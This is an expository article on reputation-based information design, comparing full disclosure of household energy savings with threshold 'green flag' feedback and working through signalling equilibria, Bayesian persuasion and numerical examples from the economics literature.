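# Coarse or Full Feedback: Designing What an Audience Sees When Agents Care About Their Reputation

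## What the designer controls and what the agent wants

Information design, a branch of game theory and information economics, studies how someone who controls what other people see can use that control to influence behaviour. Part of the field deals with reputation. A person or firm does something costly, such as saving electricity, giving to charity or working hard, partly because others will judge them by it. Someone else, such as a power company, charity or school, sees what they did and decides how much to show those others: the exact figure, a pass mark, a few grades, or nothing.

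The main question is which kind of feedback leads to the best behaviour. Reiffers-Masson and Sundaresan (2019), in *Reputation-Based Information Design for Inducing Prosocial Behavior*, showed that under some conditions people who care about their reputation do more when others can see only whether they passed a mark, even though the exact figure would show every bit of their effort.

### The players and the payoff

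Their example is a company that supplies electricity to households at a subsidised price. It would like households to use less, because it could sell the saved power to customers who pay more, but taxing household electricity is unpopular. The company does have a meter in every house, and neighbours who think well of people who save power. It could publish every household's figure. Or it could put a green flag in front of each house whose use that day was below some limit, and do nothing at the other houses. (They had in mind a 2007 psychology experiment on household energy use by Schultz and colleagues.)

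The household here is the *agent*, the one whose action people judge. The neighbours are the *audience*: they see the feedback and form an opinion. The company is the *designer*, who chooses the feedback. The action, a, is the amount of energy the household saves, so a limit on use amounts to a minimum mark, t, on savings. Each household also has a *type*, w, which measures how much it wants to save power for its own reasons. A household knows its own w. The neighbours know only how w varies across the population. Events go in this order:

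1. The company announces what it will publish for each possible level of saving.
2. Each household, knowing its own w and the company's rule, decides how much to save.
3. The company reads the meters and publishes what the rule requires.
4. The neighbours look at the feedback and estimate each household's w.

Each household chooses a to make the following as large as possible:

aw − αa²/2 + β·E[w | feedback]

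The first term is the satisfaction of saving power for its own sake, which is greater for households with a high w. The second is the cost, which grows with the square of a, so each further unit of saving is harder than the last. α sets how steeply the cost rises. In the last term, E[w | feedback] is the household's *reputation*, the average w the neighbours would expect given what they see. The *reputational weight*, β, is how much the household values one unit of reputation.

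Without the last term, the household saves until the burden of one more unit equals the satisfaction from it, which happens at a = w/α. With α = 1 and w = 0.5, it saves 0.5 and gets a payoff of 0.125. Saving 0.7 would reduce its payoff before reputation to 0.105, so it will save that much only if the neighbours' opinion makes up the 0.02 difference. With β = 0.1, their estimate of w has to rise by at least 0.2.

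Whether it rises by that much depends on what the other households do. If nearly everyone earns the flag, neighbours learn little about a household from seeing one, but they think very badly of a household without one. If only the keenest few earn it, a flag is a great honour, and going without one does little harm to a household's reputation. So a household's best choice depends on the neighbours' beliefs, which depend on what households choose. Economists therefore look for an *equilibrium*, a pattern in which every household does what is best for it given the neighbours' beliefs, and those beliefs are correct given what households do.

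The neighbours only judge. In a more formal version, Reiffers-Masson and Sundaresan have them guess w, with a penalty equal to the square of the error. The best guess is the average w among households with the same feedback, which is the reputation term.

### Where the reputation term comes from

This way of writing down the wish to look good comes mostly from Bénabou and Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, though Giacomo Corneo had used a similar idea in 1997 to explain why workers join unions. In their model people have three motives for a good deed: they care about the cause, they may get paid, and they want others to think well of them. If p is the payment for each unit of a, the payoff is

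(v_a + v_y·p)·a − C(a) + x·[γ_a·E(v_a | a, p) − γ_y·E(v_y | a, p)]

Here v_a is how much the person cares about the cause, v_y is how much he cares about money, and C(a) is the cost. The bracket represents his concern for reputation. He wants others to believe that he is public-spirited and that he isn't greedy, and γ_a and γ_y are the weights he puts on each. The factor x is visibility, which covers how likely others are to notice the action, how many hear about it and how long they remember.

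The household's payoff is a simple case of this, with the payment set to zero. If caring about money is unrelated to caring about the cause, the audience then learns nothing about greed from the action, and that part of the bracket is constant. Writing w for v_a and β for x·γ_a gives the formula from the last section, for the case where the audience sees a exactly.

The evidence that people care about being seen is fairly good. Bénabou and Tirole point out that fewer than 1 percent of donations are typically anonymous, even though anonymous donors get the same tax deduction. They also cite Patricia Funk's study of Switzerland, where voting by mail made voting easier but also hid who had voted. Total turnout did not rise, and in small communes it fell.

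A blood-donation experiment by Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson suggests how delicate the motive is. Without payment, 52 percent of women and 28 percent of men agreed to join a donor programme. When the researchers offered about $7, the women's rate fell to 30 percent and the men's rose to 37 percent, though the men's increase was not statistically significant. When people could give the money to a cancer charity, the women's rate rose back to 53 percent. Bénabou and Tirole's explanation is that payment makes a good deed look less good, and that this affects women more because they care more about seeming caring. The results fit this explanation, but the experiment had only 238 subjects and didn't test the assumption about women.

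The model also applies when the audience is a person's own future self. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that people forget their motives more easily than their actions, so a person may judge himself later by what he did, and behave well now with that in mind.

### Feedback rules and commitment

In Bénabou and Tirole's model, the designer can make an action more or less visible, but anyone who sees the action sees all of it. In Reiffers-Masson and Sundaresan's model, everyone sees something, and the designer decides how much detail they see.

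A *feedback rule* is a function L that maps what the designer observes to what the audience sees. Under *full disclosure*, L(a) = a, and the neighbours see the exact figure. Under *coarse feedback*, they see only which category the action falls in, as when a charity lists its donors as bronze, silver or gold. The simplest coarse rule is the *threshold rule*, which has two categories, below t and at or above t. The green flag is an example. The opposite extreme from full disclosure is a rule that publishes the same thing whatever the household does, which is equivalent to publishing nothing.

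A rule can also involve chance. Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, gives the example of a school whose grades depend partly on attendance. If attendance is unrelated to ability, two equally able students can get different grades, and the difference looks random to an employer who cares only about ability.

All of this requires *commitment*, meaning that the designer announces the rule beforehand and then follows it whatever the results. The power company doesn't move the limit after reading the meters or give flags to houses that just missed it. If households suspected that it might, they would have less reason to aim for the limit. Bergemann and Morris treat this as the literal reading of information design, in which a real designer can commit to whatever information arrangement suits him best.

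Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) argue in *Bayesian Persuasion* that commitment is a weaker assumption than it looks, because many institutions come close to it. Schools publish grading policies, university departments follow fixed procedures for tenure reviews, and medical researchers must register a trial before enrolling anyone if they want a leading journal to consider it. Kamenica adds that a school may already know how able each student is when it picks its grading policy. With a large student body this makes no difference, as long as employers know how the school turns ability into grades.

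### Persuasion when the facts don't change

Most work on this kind of design starts from Kamenica and Gentzkow's paper. They asked whether someone can change a rational person's decision just by choosing what information she gets, when she knows exactly what he is doing. Their example is a prosecutor and a judge.

The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and she considers both kinds of mistake equally bad. So she convicts when guilt is more likely than innocence, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume she also convicts at even odds, when she is indifferent. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. Both initially believe there is a 30 percent chance of guilt. The prosecutor chooses the investigation, meaning which witnesses to call and tests to run, and the law requires him to report the full result.

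If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge always acquits. If the investigation uncovers the whole truth, she convicts 30 percent of the time. He can get more convictions than either approach gives him, as Liang (2022) explains with bins in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*. Suppose three of ten defendants are guilty. A perfect investigation puts those three in a "convict" bin and the other seven in an "acquit" bin. If the prosecutor moves one innocent defendant into the "convict" bin, three of the four people in it are guilty, so the judge still convicts all four. If he moves three, exactly half of the six people in the bin are guilty, and she still convicts. If he moved a fourth, she would acquit the whole bin, so he stops at three.

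The resulting investigation points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones. The judge convicts 60 percent of defendants even though she knows that only 30 percent are guilty, and she isn't making a mistake, given what she knows. This works because she convicts whenever she is at least 50 percent sure of guilt. Being 90 percent sure helps the prosecutor no more than being 50 percent sure, so he has the investigation implicate innocent people until her certainty falls to 50 percent.

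### Why average reputation cannot rise

The prosecutor cannot change the judge's average belief that the defendant is guilty. After the investigation, the judge is certain he is innocent 40 percent of the time and thinks guilt and innocence equally likely the other 60 percent. The average probability she assigns to guilt is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, the same as before the investigation.

For every possible investigation, if the audience knows the rule and reasons correctly, its beliefs after seeing the feedback must average to its belief beforehand. Kamenica and Gentzkow call this *Bayes plausibility*. They also proved that it is the only limit when the facts are given, so some rule will produce any spread of beliefs that averages to the starting belief.

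The same arithmetic applies to the neighbours. Suppose w is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across households, so the average is 0.5. If the company publishes nothing, every household has a reputation of 0.5. If the neighbours can work out every w exactly, reputations run from 0 to 1 and average 0.5. If the 60 percent of households with the highest w have a flag, the average w is 0.7 among them and 0.2 among the rest, so the average reputation is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5. Each group's reputation is its own average w, so the average reputation across all households always equals their average w. A flag can therefore raise some households' reputations only by lowering others'.

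Bénabou and Tirole write that "the pursuit of esteem is a zero-sum game", provided that people value reputation in proportion to its size and that how much they value it does not depend on their type. Suppose half the people have w = 0 and half have w = 1. If each values his reputation at its square root, full disclosure gives an average value of 0.5, while publishing nothing gives everyone a reputation of 0.5, which is worth about 0.71. Hiding information therefore makes people happier with their reputations on average. Now suppose people value reputation in proportion to its size, but β = 1 for those with w = 1 and β = 0 for the rest. The average value is then 0.5 under full disclosure and only 0.25 when nothing is published, so revealing information is better. The audience must also understand the rule. Neighbours who thought a flag meant more than it does could end up with an inflated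 opinion of everybody.

### When the person being judged reacts to the rule

In the courtroom, the prosecutor cannot change whether the defendant is guilty. Only the judge responds to the information, and the prosecutor gains because the judge switches from acquitting to convicting when her estimate of the probability of guilt reaches 50 percent.

The power company, by contrast, doesn't care about any decision the neighbours make. A household's payoff rises in a straight line with its reputation, so there is no jump to exploit, and the publication rule can't change the average reputation. If households saved the same amount whatever the company published, the choice of rule wouldn't change any total in the formula. The rule matters only because households know it in advance and change how much they save in response. Through the rule, the company controls how a household's reputation varies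 with its action.

If the company publishes nothing, a household's reputation is the same whatever it does, so the household saves w/α. If the company publishes exact figures, reputation rises steadily with saving. With a flag, reputation jumps at the mark and is flat on either side, so it only encourages households to reach the mark. The company doesn't directly choose the size of the jump, which depends on which households try to earn the flag. This makes the company's problem harder than the prosecutor's, because a distribution of reputations with the right average may still be unattainable if households would not choose the actions that lead to it.

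Boleslavsky and Kim (2018), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Moral Hazard*, illustrate the difference by turning the prosecutor into a school, the defendant into a student and the judge into a firm. The firm hires the student if it thinks he is at least 50 percent likely to be skilled. The school and the student both want him to get the job, which is worth 1 to him. If the chance that he is skilled is fixed at 30 percent, the school's best grading policy is the same as the prosecutor's. It gives the good grade to every skilled student and to 3/7 of the unskilled ones, and the student gets the job 60 percent of the time.

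Now suppose he is skilled with probability 30 percent if he works, which costs him 1/5, and is certainly unskilled if he doesn't. Under the old policy, working gives him 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. Not working gives him 3/7, or about 0.43, the chance that an unskilled student gets the good grade. So he doesn't work, the firm realises this, and nobody hires him. To make working worthwhile, the school can give the good grade to at most 1/3 of unskilled students. His chance of getting the job falls from 60 to about 53 percent, and the firm gains because 9/16 of the students with good grades are now skilled, up from 1/2.

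Working makes the student more skilled, so effort changes what the firm is trying to find out, and the firm's average belief can rise from 0 to 30 percent. For a given level of effort, though, the firm's beliefs must still average to the true probability that the student is skilled. Saving electricity, by contrast, doesn't change a household's w, so the average belief about households can't change.

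### Known type or unknown ability

So far the household knows its own w, and the company's meter shows exactly what the household did. Charitable donations are often similar, since the donor knows how much he cares and the charity knows how much he gave. In both cases the action is a signal. People of different types may *separate*, choosing different actions that let the audience tell them apart, or *pool*, ending up with the same feedback. A feedback rule changes behaviour by changing which types are worth imitating.

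A new employee, by contrast, may know no more about his own ability, η, than his employer does. He chooses an effort, e, and the employer sees only his output, y, which mixes ability, effort and luck. Since he knows nothing about his ability that others don't, his effort can't reveal it, and the audience learns about it from his output. He still has a reason to work, because better results make him look more able. Economists call this incentive *career concerns*. Boleslavsky and Kim's student is also an example, since he doesn't know whether his work will make him skilled or which grade he will get.

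The averaging limit applies in both situations, but a pass mark works differently in each. A household that wants the flag can save exactly t, whereas luck may push an employee's output above or below the mark, so extra effort only improves his chances of passing.

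## Working out behaviour when every action is published

Suppose the power company publishes exactly how much each household saves, a. A household's reputation among its neighbours, x(a), then depends only on a. The household chooses a to maximise aw − αa²/2 + βx(a). Since x(a) and the households' choices depend on each other, we have to solve for both together.

### Solving for the equilibrium

At the household's best choice, a tiny change in saving makes no difference to its payoff. This gives the first-order condition

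w − αa + βx′(a) = 0

Here x′(a), the slope of reputation, is how much the neighbours' estimate of w rises for each further unit saved. If the slope were zero, the household would save w/α, as it does when the company publishes nothing. When the slope is positive, the household saves βx′(a)/α more than that.

To find the slope, Reiffers-Masson and Sundaresan guess that households with a higher w save more, and check the guess at the end. The guess is sensible because saving one more unit has the same drawbacks and the same effect on reputation for every household, but a household with a higher w gets more satisfaction from it. So if one household finds the extra unit worthwhile, every household with a higher w does too. Economists call this property *single crossing*. In *Signaling Games*, a survey of models in which people reveal private information through their actions, Sobel (2007) explains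 that this property links higher types to higher actions.

If no two types save the same amount, the neighbours can work back from the published figure to the household's w. Their estimate is then exactly right, so x(a) = w. Putting x in place of w in the first-order condition gives

x = αa − βx′

Every solution to this differential equation has slope x′(a) = α + ζe^(−a/β), where ζ is a constant that the equation does not determine.

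The household with w = 0 determines the constant ζ. Its neighbours can identify it, so its reputation is 0, the lowest possible. Saving power is inconvenient and brings it no satisfaction, so it saves nothing. Putting w = 0 and a = 0 into the first-order condition gives x′(0) = 0, which means that ζ = −α. *Incentive Compatibility in Signaling Games with a Continuum of Types* (Mailath, 1987) shows that a starting condition like this also guarantees that actions change smoothly with type, provided that no type wants to imitate another, so using calculus requires no extra assumption.

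The slope of reputation is

x′(a) = α(1 − e^(−a/β))

and putting this into the first-order condition gives the amount each household saves:

a = w/α + β(1 − e^(−a/β))

The slope is positive whenever a is above zero, so households with a higher w do save more, and the guess was right.

The theorem in Reiffers-Masson and Sundaresan's 2019 paper has β/α where the slope formula above has α. This is a misprint, because the paper's proof leads to α. The paper's formula for a is correct. The misprint can cause large errors. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the household with w = 1 saves 1.1, and the printed slope would give it a reputation of only 0.1.

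The same formula appears in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007), which studies people such as financial analysts who want clients to believe a figure is higher than it is, but whose cost of lying grows with the square of the exaggeration. In one of the paper's examples, the report exceeds the truth by exactly the amount that a household with α = 1 saves beyond its w, with β replaced by the ratio of the analyst's bias to the cost of lying.

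### How much each household saves

The second term in the formula for a is the extra saving that reputation causes. It is zero for the household with w = 0 and approaches β as a grows. For keen households, another unit of saving raises reputation by about α, which is worth about αβ to them. Each unit beyond w/α raises the marginal cost of saving by α, so they stop after about β extra units.

Since a appears on both sides of the formula, it is easiest to solve by repeated substitution. With α = 1, β = 0.1 and w = 0.3, a first guess of 0.4 gives 0.3982 on the right-hand side. Putting that back in gives 0.3981, and further rounds hardly change it. The table gives the results for several types.

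| Type (w) | Saving if the company publishes nothing | Saving under full disclosure | Push from reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.048 | 0.038 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.184 | 0.084 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.295 | 0.095 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.398 | 0.098 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.000 | 0.100 |

If w is spread evenly between 0 and 1, average saving is 0.5 when the company publishes nothing and about 0.595 under full disclosure. The full-disclosure average would be 0.6 if reputation raised every household's saving by the full β, but households with w near 0 raise theirs by less.

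The push to save more is tiny only when w is very close to 0. Near w = 0, saving is roughly √(2βw/α), which rises so steeply that the household with w = 0.01 saves almost five times what it would in private. The slope of reputation is so low there because households with w between 0 and 0.01 save anywhere from 0 to 0.048, so the neighbours learn little about w from a small difference in saving.

### Why households pay for a reputation that cannot rise on average

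The average reputation is still 0.5, so taken together households have spent effort on a contest that leaves their average standing where it was.

No household can gain by changing its saving alone. A household with w = 0.3 saves 0.398 and gets a payoff of 0.070, including 0.03 from reputation. If it went back to saving 0.3, its satisfaction net of cost would rise by 0.005, but the neighbours would infer that its w was about 0.205, and it would lose almost 0.010 in reputation. Saving 0.5 would convince them that its w was 0.4, but the gain in reputation would be smaller than the loss from the extra saving. If the neighbours could see w directly, the household would save 0.3, have the same reputation as now and get a payoff of 0.075.

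Frankel and Kartik (2026), in *How Wasteful is Signaling?*, measure this kind of loss as a share of what a person would gain if the audience could recognise his type without his having to signal it. In the textbook example the share is exactly half for every type. In a broad class of models the share doesn't change when the stakes rise or the action becomes harder.

Frankel and Kartik's measure gives a different pattern for the households. The household with w = 0.01 uses up about 73 percent of its gain, the one with w = 0.3 about 16 percent, and the one with w = 0.9 about 6 percent. Doubling β to 0.2 raises the last figure to 11 percent. The pattern differs because Frankel and Kartik's agents act only to be recognised, whereas households would save w/α anyway. Saving slightly more than they prefer does them little harm, and for a keen household the extra saving is small compared with the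 reputation it protects.

The loss also falls only on the households. On average, each gives up about 0.005 of its payoff, while the company gets the extra saving it wanted, 0.095 units of power per household.

### What the result depends on

The solution starts from the household with w = 0. If the lowest type in the population were 0.2, and the neighbours knew it, the same reasoning would start there. The household with w = 0.2 would save 0.2 instead of 0.295, because nobody could mistake it for a lower type. The household with w = 0.3 would save 0.384, slightly less than before, and the one with w = 0.9 would hardly change. If there were no lowest type, the push would be the same for everyone. Bénabou and Tirole solve that case, with types that follow a bell curve. In their model the push equals the reputational weight at every type, and the slope of reputation equals the cost parameter,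 which is also what the corrected formula above gives for keen households. In data, a lowest type would show up as a push that shrinks towards the bottom of the range.

Reiffers-Masson and Sundaresan call their equilibrium unique, but their proof considers only equilibria in which higher types save more. Sobel points out that signalling models usually have other equilibria, which depend on what the audience would think of actions that nobody takes. In the example, suppose every household with w up to 0.1 saves exactly 0.1 and every other household saves w + 0.1. Suppose also that the neighbours would assume w = 0 if they saw a household save less than 0.1, or an amount in the gap between 0.1 and 0.2. Then no household would gain by changing how much it saves. Average saving is again 0.595, but the neighbours can't tell households in the bottom tenth apart.

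This equilibrium depends on a strange belief about households that save slightly more than 0.1, since the keenest household in the group has the most to gain from doing so. Economists often impose a condition called D1, which requires the audience to attribute a surprising action to whoever has the most to gain from it. Under D1, the group would no longer all save 0.1, because its keenest members could improve their reputations by saving a little more. Kartik and colleagues expect a similar condition to leave only the fully revealing equilibrium in their model too.

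A household can't save more power than it would have used, and this limit changes behaviour at the top of the range. If the most anyone could save were 1, households with w above about 0.84 would all save 1, and nobody would save between about 0.94 and 1. Those with w between 0.84 and 0.9 could have saved less, but saving 1 gives them the same reputation as the keenest households. Sobel describes this pooling at a ceiling, as do Kartik and colleagues. It would show up as a cluster of households at the maximum with a gap just below it.

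The formula also assumes that each extra unit of reputation is worth the same. Reiffers-Masson and Sundaresan suggest that people with a good reputation might relax if this were not so, but leave the case for later work. A numerical solution of the first-order condition confirms this for households that value reputation at its square root. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the push is about 0.18 for a household with w = 0.09 and only about 0.055 for one with w = 0.9. A push that first rises and then falls as w increases would therefore be evidence against the linear version.

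Under full disclosure the neighbours need to know the lowest type, α and β, but not exactly how w varies across the population. The shape of the distribution doesn't appear in the formula for a and affects only averages such as 0.595. Frankel and Kartik likewise solve their model for any distribution without gaps. With a threshold the shape matters directly, because the neighbours must estimate the average w of a whole group.

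With α = 1, neighbours who overlooked the reputational motive would take each household's saving to be its w, so they would think that the household with w = 0.3 had a w of 0.398. If households realised this, every household, including the one with w = 0, would save β more than in private. Average saving would be 0.6, and so would the neighbours' average estimate of w, although the true average is 0.5. An average estimate above the true average would therefore show that the neighbours were overlooking the motive.

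Neighbours also find it harder to interpret an action when households differ in β and nobody can see by how much. A large saving might then come from a household that cares about saving power or from one that cares about its image. Bénabou and Tirole show that this flattens the slope of reputation, and that publicity flattens it further. The slope is steepest, at its full value, when everyone has the same image concern. If differences in image concern and in motivation would spread actions out equally at the full slope, their formula gives an actual slope 68 percent as steep. If actions then become ten times as visible, the slope falls to 20 percent of its full value, so the average push roughly triples instead of growing tenfold. At very high visibility, the push grows only with the cube root of visibility.

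## Working out behaviour when only a threshold is published

Now suppose the power company puts a green flag in front of every house that saves at least t, and publishes nothing else. The neighbours can then form only two opinions, c₁, the average w of households without a flag, and c₂, the average w of households with one. A household that saves just under t has the same reputation as one that saves nothing, and a household that saves exactly t has the same reputation as the one that saves the most.

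In *Bunching*, a survey of how people respond to breaks in their incentives, Kleven (2016) calls a jump like the one at t a notch. A kink is a point where only the slope changes.

### Who saves exactly the mark

A household with w of αt or more would save at least t in private. It gets the flag anyway, and saving more would add nothing to its reputation, so it saves w/α.

A household with a lower w has two sensible options. It can save its private amount, w/α, and go without the flag, which gives it w²/(2α) + βc₁. Or it can save exactly t, which gives it tw − αt²/2 + βc₂. Saving more than t makes no sense, because t is already more than it would like. Comparing the two payoffs, it goes for the flag if

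(αt − w)²/(2α) ≤ β(c₂ − c₁)

The left side is what the household loses by stretching from w/α to t, and it grows with the square of the distance. The right side is what the better reputation is worth. The two sides are equal for a household with w = u, where

u = αt − √(2αβ(c₂ − c₁))

If this comes out negative, even a household with w = 0 prefers to stretch, and u is 0. (One line of Reiffers-Masson and Sundaresan's proof prints the root as √(2αβc₂ − c₁), which is a misprint.) Households therefore fall into three groups:

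- those with w below u save w/α and get no flag
- those with w between u and αt save exactly t
- those with w of αt or more save w/α and get the flag

Households in the middle group *bunch*, meaning that they differ in w but all save the minimum that earns the flag. Nobody saves between u/α and t, because extra saving is worthwhile only if it brings a household up to t. The same pattern appears in lists of charitable donors, where Harbaugh (1998) found that most people give exactly the minimum for their category. The company can still work out w from the meter readings of households outside the middle group, but the neighbours can't.

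### Finding the two reputations

So far c₁ and c₂ were given. But they depend on which households earn the flag, which depends on u, and u depends on the gap between c₁ and c₂. An equilibrium is a value of u that leads back to itself, which mathematicians call a *fixed point*. Write X(u) for the gap in average w between households above u and households below it. Unless everyone earns the flag, u must satisfy

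(αt − u)²/(2α) = βX(u)

When w is spread evenly between 0 and 1, households below u have an average w of u/2 and those above it have an average of (1 + u)/2, so the gap is ½ wherever u lies. The formula becomes u = αt − √(αβ). With α = 1, β = 0.1 and t = 0.6, u is about 0.284, c₁ is 0.142 and c₂ is 0.642. The flag is worth 0.05 to every household, which is more than the 0.045 that the household with w = 0.3 loses by stretching to 0.6, so it stretches. The household with w = 0.2 would lose 0.08, so it stays at 0.2.

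For other populations, the gap depends on u. Suppose households with a low w are the most common, and the density falls linearly to zero at w = 1. The gap is then 2/(3(2 − u)), and solving the equation numerically gives a u of about 0.318 for the same mark.

Reiffers-Masson and Sundaresan prove that at least one equilibrium always exists. As u rises from 0 to αt, the left side of the equation falls to zero, while the right side is still positive at αt. So either the two sides are equal at some u in this range, or the right side is higher throughout and every household earns the flag. If t is greater than √(2βE[w]/α), where E[w] is the average type, the left side is higher at u = 0, so they must be equal somewhere in the range. At lower marks, it is an equilibrium for everyone to earn the flag.

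They also show that there is only one equilibrium if the gap rises with u. A constant gap, as in the uniform example, is also enough, because a falling curve can cross a flat or rising one only once.

### Who saves more and who saves less

The table compares the flag, still with the mark at 0.6 and w spread evenly, with the other two rules.

| Type (w) | Saving if the company publishes nothing | Saving with a flag at 0.6 | Saving under full disclosure |
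|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.295 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.398 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.600 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.000 |

When a flag replaces exact figures, the household with w = 0.3 saves 50% more, while the households with w = 0.2 and w = 0.9 drop back to what they would save in private. Only households with w between 0.284 and 0.5, a little over a fifth of the population, save more under the flag. The rest save less because the target is either too hard for them or one they have already passed.

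To get the average, start from private saving, which averages 1/(2α). Only the middle group adds to it. The household at u adds the most, αt − u divided by α, and the extra shrinks in a straight line to nothing at αt. Summing over an even spread of households gives the area of a triangle, (αt − u)²/(2α). If u is above zero, αt − u is √(αβ) and the area is β/2. If everyone earns the flag, u is 0 and the area is αt²/2. So average saving is

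1/(2α) + ½·min(αt², β)

for any mark up to 1/α, the most that any household would save in private. In the example this is 0.55, compared with 0.595 under full disclosure, though other populations can reverse that order.

Once the mark t reaches √(β/α), about 0.32 here, the total extra saving no longer depends on it. Raising t from 0.32 to 1 slides the triangle along the population, so the same total comes from keener households. With the mark at 0.32, nearly every household with w below 0.32 stretches to reach it, while with the mark at 1, the households that stretch have w above 0.68. If w is spread evenly, a company that cares only about the total has no reason to prefer one of these marks to the other. Otherwise, it would want the triangle to sit where households are most numerous.

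### Why there can be more than one equilibrium

Suppose a few households just above u give up the flag. They were the least keen flag-holders, so the average w among the remaining flag-holders rises. They are keener than the households they join, so the average w among households without flags rises too. Both groups now have a better reputation, so whether the flag is worth more or less than before depends on which average rose further.

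If the gap has widened, the flag is worth more and some households that gave up will want it back. If it has narrowed, more households may give up too. Bénabou and Tirole (2025), in *Laws and Norms*, study the same gap for yes-or-no actions such as voting, and call its two parts honour and stigma. Drawing on earlier work by Jewitt and others, they report that the gap rises with u if the density of types falls throughout, and falls with u if the density rises throughout. If the density has a single peak, the gap is smallest somewhere in the middle.

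So people reinforce each other's behaviour most when nearly everyone does the right thing and only the least public-spirited don't. Bénabou and Tirole cite a study by Besley, Jensen and Persson of British local taxes, which about 97 percent of people paid until the government brought in an unpopular poll tax in 1990. Evasion then rose to about 15 percent and was still above its old level in 2009, although the government had dropped the tax in 1993. A weakened stigma would explain this, but so would a lasting grudge against the councils, or people having learned how easy it was not to pay.

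A falling gap doesn't always produce several equilibria. If the density rises in a straight line from zero at w = 0, the gap falls from 2/3 to 1/3 as u goes from 0 to 1. With α = 1, there is still only one equilibrium unless the mark is above 2, twice what the keenest household would save in private. Several equilibria require the gap to fall quickly compared with the cost of stretching, which is more likely when people come in distinct kinds.

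Cartwright and Patel (2011) work out such a case in *How Category Reporting Can Improve Fundraising*. In one version of their example, half of a charity's donors are generous and would give 2 if nobody were looking, and the other half are miserly and would give 1. Giving a different amount costs a donor the square of the difference, which is the household's cost with α = 2. A donor gains 1 if the audience is certain that the donor is generous, and 0.5 if it thinks the probability is one half.

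Suppose the charity lists everyone who gives at least 2.8. In one equilibrium, generous donors give 2.8 and miserly ones give 1, so the average gift is 1.9. Giving 2.8 instead of 2 lowers a generous donor's payoff by 0.64, leaving esteem aside, but a donor who stayed off the list would look miserly and lose 1 in esteem. In the other equilibrium, nobody is on the list, and the audience thinks each donor is equally likely to be generous or miserly. A generous donor who gave 2.8 would gain at most 0.5 in esteem, which is less than the 0.64 loss, so generous donors give 2 and the average gift is 1.5.

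The bad equilibrium survives even if the audience is certain that the first person on the list is generous, because the calculation already assumes this. With exact figures, a generous donor in a crowd could stand out by giving slightly more than a miserly one ever would, but with a list, no increase is visible until the donation reaches 2.8.

Cartwright and Patel's formulas give both equilibria for any mark from about 2.71 to 3. If 90 percent of donors are generous, the range starts at about 2.32, because donors already have a good name when nobody is listed. A charity can stay below the range, which in the even case costs it at most 0.15 of the average gift compared with a mark of 3. Or it can try to get donors to expect the better outcome, which Cartwright and Patel suggest may be one use of the large early gifts that charities like to announce.

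### Marks that are too low or too high

With w spread evenly there is no such trap, but the company can still choose a bad mark. If it sets the mark at 0.2, every household earns the flag and has a reputation of 0.5, so the neighbours learn nothing. Households with w below 0.2 do save more to earn the flag, but average saving is only 0.52. The company could raise the mark to 0.316 and every household would still earn the flag.

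Reiffers-Masson and Sundaresan's example stops at marks of 1/α, but the same method works for higher marks. At 1.2 no household would reach the mark in private, and only those with w above about 0.884 stretch to reach it. Average saving is 0.53, because the triangle of extra saving is now cut off at w = 1. At 1.316 even the household with w = 1 gives up, and average saving falls back to 0.5. The company has a wide safe range of marks in the middle and gets less saving at either end. In practice it doesn't know α or the spread of w, so it can't be sure where the safe range ends.

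### Beliefs about a failure that nobody commits

When the mark is 0.2, even the least keen household, with w = 0, saves 0.2. This costs it 0.02 and brings it no satisfaction, but it avoids being the only house without a flag. Since every house has a flag, the neighbours have no record of what kind of household fails. Bayes' rule, which says how to update beliefs on evidence, doesn't determine what they would believe about a house without a flag, because that event has probability zero.

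The equilibrium holds if the neighbours would assume that a household without a flag has a w of 0.3 or less, because avoiding the drop from 0.5 is then worth at least 0.02. If they assumed it was average, the household would have no reason to save anything. When every household has a flag, Reiffers-Masson and Sundaresan's formula sets c₁ to 0, the value it approaches as the group without flags shrinks to nothing.

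Camboni, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Signaling Design*, offer a reason for beliefs like this one. They study schools that choose how finely to grade students' effort, and extend the D1 condition to coarse grades. Employers attribute an unexpected grade to the students with the most to gain from it, assuming that each student earns it with the least effort possible. By the same reasoning, the audience would attribute a missing flag to the household with w = 0, which gains the most from ignoring the mark. It would save 0.02, compared with 0.005 for the household with w = 0.1 and nothing for those with w of 0.2 or more.

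The same reasoning applies to flags that nobody is expected to earn. With the mark at 1.2, there is also an equilibrium in which no household tries, provided the neighbours would infer a w of at most 0.7 from a surprise flag. That belief is odd, because the keenest household has the most to gain from earning the flag. Under Camboni and colleagues' condition, the neighbours would infer w = 1, so the keenest households would try for the flag and the equilibrium would fail. The donors' bad equilibrium survives this test because the audience there already holds the most favourable belief it can about a donor who is unexpectedly listed.

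Real neighbours may not reason this way, but they don't entirely need to, because a belief that is too kind tends to correct itself. If neighbours didn't think badly of a missing flag at a mark of 0.2, the least keen households would stop trying. The houses without flags would then belong to people with a w close to 0, and once the neighbours realised this, a missing flag would be a disgrace again.

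Suppose the meters fail to give the flag to 1 percent of the households that earn it, whatever their w. Some households then always lack a flag, so Bayes' rule determines their reputation, and most of them did earn the flag. With the mark at 0.2, about 0.6 percent of households deliberately miss it in equilibrium, and a household without a flag has a reputation of about 0.31, well above 0. Average saving hardly changes. If the error rate were 10 percent, about 4 percent of households would deliberately miss the mark, hidden among those that lack a flag because of an error.

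## Deciding whether categories beat full disclosure, and how many to use

When w is spread evenly between 0 and 1, exact figures do better than a flag (0.595 versus 0.55), but a flag can do better under a different spread of types.

### When a single mark does better

Under full disclosure, reputation never adds more than β to a household's saving, as the formula in "Working out behaviour when every action is published" shows. A flag that adds more than β on average therefore wins. Reiffers-Masson and Sundaresan give three conditions that together guarantee this:

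- the density of types, f(w), falls throughout, so a lower w is always more common than a higher one
- ∫₀^(αt) (t − w/α) f(w) dw > β
- βE[w] > αt²/2

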